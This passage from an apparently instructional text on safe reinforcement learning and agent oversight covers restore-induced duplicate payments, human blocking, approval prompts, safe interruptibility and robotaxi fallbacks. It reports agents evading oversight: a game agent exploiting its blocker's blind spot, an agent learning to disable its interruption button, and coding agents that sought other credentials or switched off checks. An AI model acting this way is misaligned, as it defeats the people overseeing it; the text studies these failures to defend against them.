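A restore can also cause new harm, because it erases the agent's record of recent actions without undoing their effects outside the system. Suppose an agent pays a 200-euro invoice and the system crashes before it saves the next checkpoint. The restored agent sees an unpaid invoice and pays again. In *ACRFence* (2026), duplicate actions of this kind occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without a restore. Crane had a related problem after the PocketOS database was restored from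 an old copy. Newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment service kept billing them.

Payment services usually prevent duplicate payments with an idempotence key, a label that marks two requests as the same. An ordinary program sends the same key when it retries. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model writes each request from scratch, so a retry may differ from the original and carry a different key. If it does, the service treats it as a second payment.

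The surrounding software, not the model, should therefore create the key and store it with a log of completed outside actions that no restore can erase. Before a restored agent acts, the software checks the log and returns the recorded result if the payment has already gone through. The log must also record which approvals the agent has used. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which tests how five agent frameworks resume after an interruption, describes an attack in which a restore revives authority that the agent has already used. If a manager approved one transfer and the agent has made it, the log has to show that the agent has used that approval.

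## Human intervention and what the agent learns from it

Some harm is irreversible, so someone has to stop the actions that would cause it before the agent takes them. A person can often recognise such an action without being able to write a rule for it. But people tire and react slowly, and a learning agent may take millions of actions.

### Blocking by hand, then by imitation

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train agents without a single catastrophe, meaning any action that the human overseer considers unacceptable under all circumstances. At each step, the overseer sees the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer substitutes a safe one and replaces the reward with a penalty. The system records the overseer's decisions and later trains an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate them. Once the Blocker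 performs well on decisions held back from its training, it replaces the overseer permanently.

Two team members watched every frame of slowed-down Atari games for the first 4.5 hours of training. Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
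| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The Road Runner result still means about a hundred deaths per million frames. The test was also fairly easy for the overseers, because changing the action at the last moment could prevent every one of these catastrophes. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier.

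Road Runner was difficult partly because the agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating Level 1. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of dying. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to die in the top right corner of the screen without being blocked, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. An agent that gains reward from a forbidden action will in effect search for the classifier's mistakes, so the classifier's accuracy on stored human decisions overstates how well it will block the agent.

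The team also tested agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was due to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place after training.

### Why a careful agent needs more supervision

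Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

In Pong, someone had to watch the new agent for about 4.4 hours to collect the Blocker's 120 examples of attempted catastrophes (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts). Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of watching around the clock.

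Harder games would also take far more time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe might be walking off a ledge, an agent could need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the labour would take a year or more and concluded that their version of the method would not scale. They suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to prevent them, or calling the person only when the agent nears danger or unfamiliar territory.

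Later robotics methods aim to learn more from each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two such methods. HIL-SERL stores a person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. RLIF gives a negative reward when the person steps in, so the correction need not be close to optimal. Such systems generally still rely on an operator to watch and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, and keeps the person as a backup.

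### Asking only when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also save a person's time by deciding for itself when to ask. In the setting of *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent sees an input x at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at that step. The chance of getting through T steps is then

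μ(x₁, a₁) · μ(x₂, a₂) · … · μ(x_T, a_T)

The agent should do nearly as well on this product as the mentor would, while asking the mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps. The agent never observes μ, because a step without a disaster does not reveal how likely one was.

In general, an agent that asks a mentor too few questions cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose the inputs lie on a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next. An agent that asks too few questions has to guess in most sections, and over a long run the small risks make catastrophe nearly certain.

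Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The mentor's choices must also carry over to similar situations, a condition called local generalisation:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x. If x and x′ are close, taking action m(x′) at x is almost as safe as asking the mentor again.

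Plaut and colleagues use an algorithm with three parts:

1. Ask at random on a small fraction of steps, and use the answers to learn to predict the mentor's action.
2. At each step, predict the mentor's action. Then find the nearest input at which the agent asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that input is more than a distance ε away, ask and do as the mentor does. Otherwise take the predicted action.

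A wrong prediction can then add at most Lε to the risk at that step, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the expected number of wrong predictions. For inputs with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). With one dimension, increasing the planned run from ten thousand steps to a hundred million raises the bound on wrong predictions about twentyfold but reduces the maximum risk each can add to a hundredth, so the bound on total added risk falls to a fifth. The bound on the fraction of steps with a question falls to a tenth.

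These comparisons are between runs of different planned lengths. Within one run, the risk still accumulates from step to step. More dimensions also slow the improvement. With ten dimensions, the run has to be 10²² times longer to reduce the bound on the rate of questions by a factor of ten.

Plaut and colleagues extend the result to MDPs with irreversible actions and no resets. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's when both start from the same state. Unlike several of the guarantees described earlier, this one gives an agent no credit for doing as well as possible once it has fallen into a trap.

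The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is, and the mentor must answer before the agent acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application. The agent needs a measure of distance that reflects danger, though it doesn't need to know L. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar. Liaw and Plaut add that a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical, so their agent abstains instead of asking.

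### How carefully people check approval prompts

Agents built on language models often ask for human approval because of the type of action they are about to take, rather than because the action is unfamiliar. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

Users approve almost all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the share as 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. Those figures alone do not show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. Users' responses to Claude's plans are more informative. They reject 39 per cent of them, so they do object when the question seems worth their time. Many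 users also avoid the prompts altogether, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users give the agent more autonomy than new users do.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing the prompts with an automated check.

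### Automated review of risky calls

The automated check first allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. A language model then classifies the remaining actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

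On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

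In the experiment with planted commands, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved, and testers stopped 6 that it allowed. Using both would have caught 943, so adding an inattentive person to the check makes hardly any difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The reviewer's load

The number of full-time reviewers that a team needs is

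agents × actions per hour × share reviewed × seconds per review / 3,600

Suppose each agent takes two actions a minute and a review takes 15 seconds. The last column assumes that an automated check stops 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and that a person reviews only those. Dangerous actions would add to the load.

| Agents at work | Reviewers if a person checks every action | Reviewers if a person checks false alarms only |
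|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 in parallel training runs | 500 | 2 |

The second row is realistic for a single developer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually keeps three or four sessions going at once. Checking every action would take twice the time he has. Even with one agent, a reviewer would see 50 prompts in 25 minutes. After that point, the testers caught only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands.

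If one action in a thousand is dangerous, four agents produce about 19 dangerous actions in a 40-hour week. Reviewers as inattentive as the testers would approve about 17 of them, and the automated check would miss two or three. Two or three a week is tolerable if someone can undo them, but not if one deletes the only copy of a database. The few irreversible actions should therefore go to a person who has time to examine them and sees few other requests. The team can measure the reviewer's attention by occasionally including a fake dangerous request that the software never carries out.

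### What the agent should do while it waits

An agent waiting for an answer to a question should do nothing that the answer might forbid. It can continue with other parts of the task, as long as it only reads data or takes steps it can exactly reverse. If no answer comes, the software should treat silence as a refusal. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some systems could block any action that might lead somewhere new and let a person judge it later, so that nobody has to watch continuously.

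When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

An approval can also go out of date. A folder that was empty when the agent asked to delete it may contain someone's work an hour later. The software should tie each approval to one exact action and check that the relevant facts still hold before carrying it out.

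Waiting for a person's answer is harder for a moving machine. At 2 metres per second, the cart from the section on filters would travel 10 metres if the person took 5 seconds to answer, and it would need another metre to stop. It must either ask at least 11 metres before the edge or stop before asking.

### Why some learners avoid interruptions

An intervention becomes part of the agent's experience, so the agent may learn something the person did not mean to teach. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Work outside then appears to yield only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside even on dry days. If it could disable its off switch, it might learn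 to do that instead.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own choice of action. Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its value estimates. Two standard algorithms move Q(s, a) towards different targets:

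Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the cleaning robot can move from the Hall to the Landing, where cleaning is worth 10 and turning back is worth 2. A person forces it to turn back half the time. With no reward for the move itself and γ at 0.9, the Q-learning target for going to the Landing is 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the Sarsa target averages 0.9 × (10 + 2)/2 = 5.4. If staying in the Hall is worth 7, the Q-learning robot still goes to the Landing, but the Sarsa robot learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They leave open whether every algorithm can be changed so easily, and are unsure about policy search, which adjusts the policy directly.

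The proofs require the stop button to fail sometimes, because the robot can learn the value of cleaning the Landing only if it is sometimes allowed to clean it. In one version of the theorem, a press works at step t with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is at most 1. If c is 1, about 7 per cent of presses fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the robot fewer chances to learn. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the robot can reach every state from every other, so they do not cover the Stairwell or any other irreversible harm.

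### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested two deep-learning agents in a small simulated warehouse. The shorter route to the goal passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the run ends. An interrupted agent keeps losing a point per step and misses the 50-point reward at the goal. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption, so an agent that presses the button scores more on average.

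An agent called A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the policy it is following, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. This result depended on a small change to the program so that Rainbow learned from the action the interruption forced on it, not the one it had proposed. Without the change, Rainbow would have attributed being stuck to the step it had proposed towards the goal.

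That is the opposite of the advice for safety filters, where recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best. The right record depends on why the person intervened. If a person blocks an action because it is dangerous, the agent should receive a penalty so that it learns to avoid the action. If the person stops the robot for maintenance or because of rain, the agent should learn nothing from it. A team should therefore log the reason for each intervention. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs can also bias learning. If people step in only when a risky manoeuvre goes wrong, the remaining records will make it look harmless.

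A penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid being caught. The Road Runner agent had no concept of an overseer, but by trial and error it reached the corner that its Blocker had failed to learn about. Language-model agents could evade oversight more directly, because they can read about the controls on them and may have tools to change them. Developers commonly train these agents with policy-gradient methods. Leike and colleagues class these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible unless modified. Coding agents usually respond to a block by finding a safer route or asking the user, but some have looked for other credentials or switched off the check that stopped them. These incidents do not show whether training on interruptions caused the behaviour. The team should keep the stop mechanism where the agent has no permission to alter it, and investigate every attempt to get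 round a block.

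## Designing the safe state and the handover to it

Stopping an agent helps only if the machine then remains harmless, so a designer works backwards from the safe state. The safe state determines what the fallback controller must do. The controller's limits determine how early it must take over, and that deadline determines how fast the monitors must be.

### Choosing the safe state

For the cart, the safe state is standing still with the brake on. It can stay like that all night without power, a network or supervision. Few systems have such a simple safe state. A quadcopter has to land first. In a data centre, servers overheat if cooling stops, so the safe state is to keep cooling under a controller that the operators trust. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft in which the safety system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves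 its permitted area. Ending the flight may wreck the aircraft, but that is better than letting it fly on over a town.

A stopped machine can also be in someone's way, and moving it to a better place can do harm too. Both have happened with robotaxis from two companies. Neither company's car is a pure reinforcement learning system, but a designer has to choose a safe state whatever method produced the driving policy.

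### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which is based on an investigation that Cruise commissioned, the robotaxi hit her at about 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her and stopped within 1.8 seconds. One-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, trapped underneath.

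According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software either pulled over or stayed put after a collision, depending on factors such as the point of impact. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and pulled over as its fallback. The car's body had hidden much of the pedestrian from its lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

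Robotaxi companies call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky option available. In this case the car was already stationary, and staying there would have blocked a lane for a while. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems, and the updated version would have kept the car still in this accident.

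A fallback that moves the machine needs separate evidence that the move is safe, and after a collision the sensors may be unable to provide that evidence. Staying still is then usually the better default, except in places such as a level crossing, where a train could hit the stopped machine.

### The Waymo stoppages

On 20 December 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation that a backlog built up. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride across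 the city.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes waits in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many stops the fallback caused. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than the remote staff could handle them, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

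Waiting for a person is a cautious choice for a single car, but it caused trouble when many cars did it at once. Suppose ten people can each answer three requests a minute. They can handle 25 requests a minute with hardly any delay, but if 36 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by six a minute. After an hour, 360 requests are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front. The network may also fail. The blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake.

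In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others. He also questions whether a car deserves its level 4 classification if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help when a human driver would not pause there. Cars at that level are supposed to reach a safe condition without a person's help. A designer can avoid dependence on that help by setting a time limit on each request for it, after which the car uses whatever it can still verify for itself to clear the junction and park.

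Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These measures deal with blackouts, but other events have stopped the cars since. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports traffic jams in November, when several cars could not get through flooded streets.

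### A trusted controller in reserve

The fallback controller has to bring the machine to the safe state from wherever the learned policy leaves it. Engineers often use a Simplex architecture for this, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine in normal conditions, and a monitor selects between it and a simple controller that the team trusts. Nagarajan and colleagues quote the engineer Lui Sha's summary of the idea, "using simplicity to control complexity". For the cart, the trusted controller only has to apply the brake fully.

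A safety filter may correct a single action and leave the policy in charge, whereas a Simplex switch takes control from the policy until some condition for returning it is met.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not be equally capable. This makes the design practical, because a team can check a braking rule on paper but can hardly do the same for a neural network that steers between obstacles. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, using one predefined manoeuvre as its fallback, a roll followed by a pull.

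Some fallbacks are too complicated to verify in advance. SOOPER's prior policy, for instance, may be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions.

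### Google's data-centre cooling

A site's existing controller can be a good fallback because the operators already know how it behaves. Google took this approach when it let an AI system control the cooling of several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picks those that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

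This system often appears in lists of reinforcement learning successes, such as the one in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning", and what they describe is closer to predictive control, in which a program uses a model to search for the best action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was. The system is therefore best treated as a related deployment, with fallbacks that would suit a reinforcement learning agent equally well.

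| When | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The system discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against the operators' limits, and the local controller checks them again |
| During operation | The system monitors the limits continuously, and the cloud and the site stay in constant contact |
| After a broken limit | Control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes |
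| At any time | Operators can override the system or leave AI control, and the site's ordinary rules take over |

Google deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, which limited the potential energy savings. Savings still grew from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. Gamble and Gao give no figures on how often the fallback took over or how well it worked, so their account is better evidence that the design was sensible than that recovery was reliable.

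A later project did use reinforcement learning, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it saved about 9 and 13 per cent of energy in live experiments at two commercial sites. The agent recommended target values for the existing controllers to follow. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it handed control back to them when none of its available actions was safe. The handover can therefore happen before anything has gone wrong.

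### Finding where the fallback works

At full speed with good brakes, the cart can stop in 1 metre, so the fallback works if the edge is more than 1 metre away. *Certified Control* (2021) defines the recovery region as the set of states from which the trusted controller can always recover, and puts the switch to that controller at the region's boundary. The region shrinks when conditions get worse. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the cart needs 2 metres to stop, and on a steep enough ramp the brake may not hold it at all.

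Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the international standards organisation ASTM and usually called F3269. It covers unmanned aircraft with software that is hard to certify by traditional means, including machine learning. In its approach, called runtime assurance, the designer surrounds the complex software with trusted parts that monitor and override it during operation, instead of proving beforehand that the software is safe.

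F3269 requires the designer to work out two kinds of area. Fᵢ is the set of conditions in which fallback number i can keep the system safe. Mⱼ is the set in which monitor number j can detect misbehaviour. The aircraft may use the system only where at least one of each works:

coverage = ( F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ) ∩ ( M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … )

If the cart's brake works on every floor but its edge sensor fails on glass, the cart has to stay off glass. The formula is not enough, because the monitor and the fallback may address different problems. For example, a smoke detector and a brake would satisfy it, but braking does not put out a battery fire. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore set the stricter condition that, wherever the system operates, some monitor must be able to trigger a suitable fallback. Cruise's car failed this condition after the collision because it could not reliably recognise a person underneath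 it.

The trusted parts must also meet the assurance level that the complex software's function would normally require. For example, if a failure of the learned autopilot could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the strictest level. The team can then update the learned part with much less recertification. ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

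### When a signal stops

Some failures raise no alarm because the part that should raise it has stopped working. The system therefore needs defaults that take effect when a signal stops, just as a railway semaphore's arm drops when its cable snaps. On the cart, a spring can apply the brake unless an electric current holds it off, so a cut wire or a flat battery stops the cart.

A watchdog timer does the same for software that hangs. The control program resets the timer in every cycle, and if no reset arrives in time, the timer cuts the current that holds the brake off. If the program resets the timer every 0.1 seconds and the timer runs for 0.2 seconds, a cart at full speed travels up to 0.4 metres before the timer expires. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but stop the cart whenever the program ran slightly late.

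A reset shows only that some part of the program is still running, so the program should send one only after it has read a fresh sensor value and finished its safety check. Otherwise a program stuck on an old reading could keep the brake released indefinitely. Remote commands need an expiry time for the same reason. For example, "drive at 2 metres per second for the next 0.2 seconds" is safer than "drive at 2 metres per second".

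Cutting a quadcopter's power in the air makes it fall, so its default fallback should be to land. This requires a second power supply and a simple flight controller that can land without the main computer. On any machine, the monitor and the fallback should share as little as possible with the learned policy. Suppose each of two edge sensors misses the edge once in 1,000 approaches. If the failures are independent, both miss it once in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, both miss it about once in 10,000, or a hundred times as often.

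The fallback also has to work without the sensor that failed. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the system computes a fallback plan in advance. When a monitor detects that perception has failed, the system follows that plan until it reaches a state from which a known recovery policy can take over. The safety guarantee holds only if the monitor detects the fault.

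### Choosing monitors

Teams commonly monitor physical limits, prediction error or model uncertainty.

| Monitor | What it compares on the cart | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Distance to the edge and stopping distance | Works whatever made the policy go wrong | Hazards that no sensor measures |
| Prediction error | Expected and measured speed after braking | Detects worn brakes or a wet floor | Faults that have not yet affected the motion |
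| Model uncertainty | Several networks' predictions of the next state | Can warn before the cart acts | Errors that all the networks share |

Some evidence shows how each performs in unfamiliar conditions. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested a physical-limit monitor on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. The monitor's switching rule came from a barrier certificate, which is closely related to the control barrier function. The system stayed safe even when an attacker manipulated the neural controller's inputs, and the monitor switched controllers only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

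In the Cruise accident, monitoring for unexpected motion detected that something was wrong without any ability to recognise a person, but only after the harm had begun. About two seconds after the car began to pull over, a front wheel spun because the trapped pedestrian was holding the car back. Two seconds later, the wheel slip put the car into a degraded mode, and it took another three seconds to stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

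Waymo's requests for confirmation resemble an uncertainty monitor. During the blackout, unusual conditions triggered the requests as they should, but the process for handling them could not cope with so many at once. Learned uncertainty can also fail in the opposite way, staying low in a dangerous situation when the networks that estimate it share an error.

These cases involve different machines and faults, so they do not show which monitor best detects unfamiliar conditions. A team can compare the monitors on its own cart by adding weight, wetting the floor and covering a sensor, well away from the edge. It should record which monitor responds first and how often each gives a false alarm. Without these results, a physical limit is the safest choice for the final trigger, because it does not depend on anyone foreseeing why the policy would fail. The other two monitors are more useful as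 early warnings.

### Setting the trigger

F3269 distinguishes between the outer bounds, which the system must never cross, and an inner threshold, at which the fallback takes over. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the system to go from the first sign of trouble to the end of the recovery without crossing the outer bounds. For the cart, the outer bound is the edge, and the delays might be as follows.

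| Source of delay | Longest time | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 0.05 s | 0.10 m |
| Wait for the next check | 0.10 s | 0.20 m |
| Monitor's calculation | 0.05 s | 0.10 m |
| Switch to the fallback | 0.02 s | 0.04 m |
| Brake takes hold | 0.08 s | 0.16 m |
| Total | 0.30 s | 0.60 m |

For a cart at speed v with a delay t and a braking rate a, the handover distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

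At full speed this comes to 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 metres. The filter described earlier braked at 1.1 metres because it assumed that the brake acts at once. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, that cart would go over the edge at about 1.4 metres per second. If a wet floor halves the braking, the handover has to start 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 metres from the edge. Handover distances of 1.6 and 2.6 metres stop the cart exactly at the edge, so a real trigger needs an added margin. The calculation should also use the longest possible delay, because the actual delay would exceed the average about half the time.

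An earlier trigger leaves less room to work at full speed, and a more sensitive one gives more false alarms. If a monitor makes 10 checks a second and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the number of needless handovers is

10 × 3,600 / 10,000 = 3.6 an hour

If staff take two minutes to clear each false alarm, the cart is idle for 12 per cent of the time. Limiting needless handovers to one per eight-hour shift would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 288,000. If real emergencies happen once in 1,000 hours, staff see 3,600 false alarms for each real one and will be tempted to switch the monitor off. A person who has learned to ignore alarms is a poor final safeguard, so the alarm should start the fallback automatically.

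One remedy is to hand over only after two alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, this reduces needless handovers to about one in 2,800 hours. The extra check takes 0.1 seconds, which moves the trigger from 1.6 to 1.8 metres. But false alarms often come in clusters. A shiny strip on the floor could cause false alarms on ten checks in a row, so the team has to measure the improvement in normal use.

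Adding monitors also adds false alarms. With three monitors like this one, any of which can start a handover, the total rises to 10.8 an hour. The team could require two of the three to agree, but this makes sense only if all three detect the same hazard. If only one can detect worn brakes, its alarm alone could not start a handover.

### Slowing down first

Not every warning calls for a full stop. ASTM allows several fallbacks and requires a rule for choosing among them, for example by picking the one with the lowest risk. The cart could respond in stages:

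| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Braking about half as strong as expected | Limit the speed to 1.5 m/s |
| One of two edge sensors lost | Limit the speed to 0.5 m/s and return for repair |
| Distance to the edge at the trigger | Brake fully |
| No reset within 0.2 seconds | Cut the current, so that the spring presses the brake on |

The speed limit in the first row lets the cart keep its normal trigger. With half the braking, the cart needs 0.45 + 1.125 = 1.575 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, just within the 1.6 metres available. From 0.5 metres per second, it needs less than 0.3 metres. The speed limit would come too late if the cart detected the weak brakes only near the edge, so it should test them at the start of each shift.

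An abrupt switch can itself cause harm, such as tipping over a tall load. F3269 requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control is transferred. If the cart's braking force builds up evenly over 0.2 seconds, the cart travels about 0.2 metres further, and the trigger has to allow for that distance.

People respond too slowly to stop the cart near the edge, but they are useful once the machine has reached its safe state, or as a second fallback when there is time. For example, in a design for a learning autopilot described by Nagarajan and colleagues, an automatic recovery function intervenes first, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

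### Handing control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the traditional Simplex design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. This rule is the simplest and often the right one after a serious fault, but with 3.6 false alarms an hour, the cart would never finish a shift. F3269 requires the monitor to support a return to the complex controller and recommends a fallback that makes this possible. For instance, the aircraft system that prevents ground collisions returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain.

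Using the same threshold to hand control to the fallback and to return it to the policy leads to rapid switching. Suppose the cart hands over 1.6 metres from the edge, then slows to 1.8 metres per second with 1.4 metres left. The handover distance at that speed is only 1.35 metres, so the policy would regain control at once. The policy would accelerate, the fallback would brake again, and the cart would jerk towards the edge.

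The usual solution is to set stricter conditions for returning control to the learned policy than for taking it away. The fallback might keep control until the cart has stopped and backed away to 3 metres from the edge, and no monitor has raised an alarm for ten seconds. The team can also limit the number of returns, so that after a third handover in an hour the cart waits for a person. This limit also depends on the false-alarm rate. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, the third handover would come after 50 minutes on average, even without any real alarms.

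The conditions for returning control to the learned policy should also depend on what caused the handover. If the policy drove too fast on a dry floor, it can have control back once the cart is clear of the edge. If the brakes are weak or a sensor has failed, the cart should wait for a repair even when it is clear of the edge. If the log does not show the cause, someone should investigate before the learned policy drives again.

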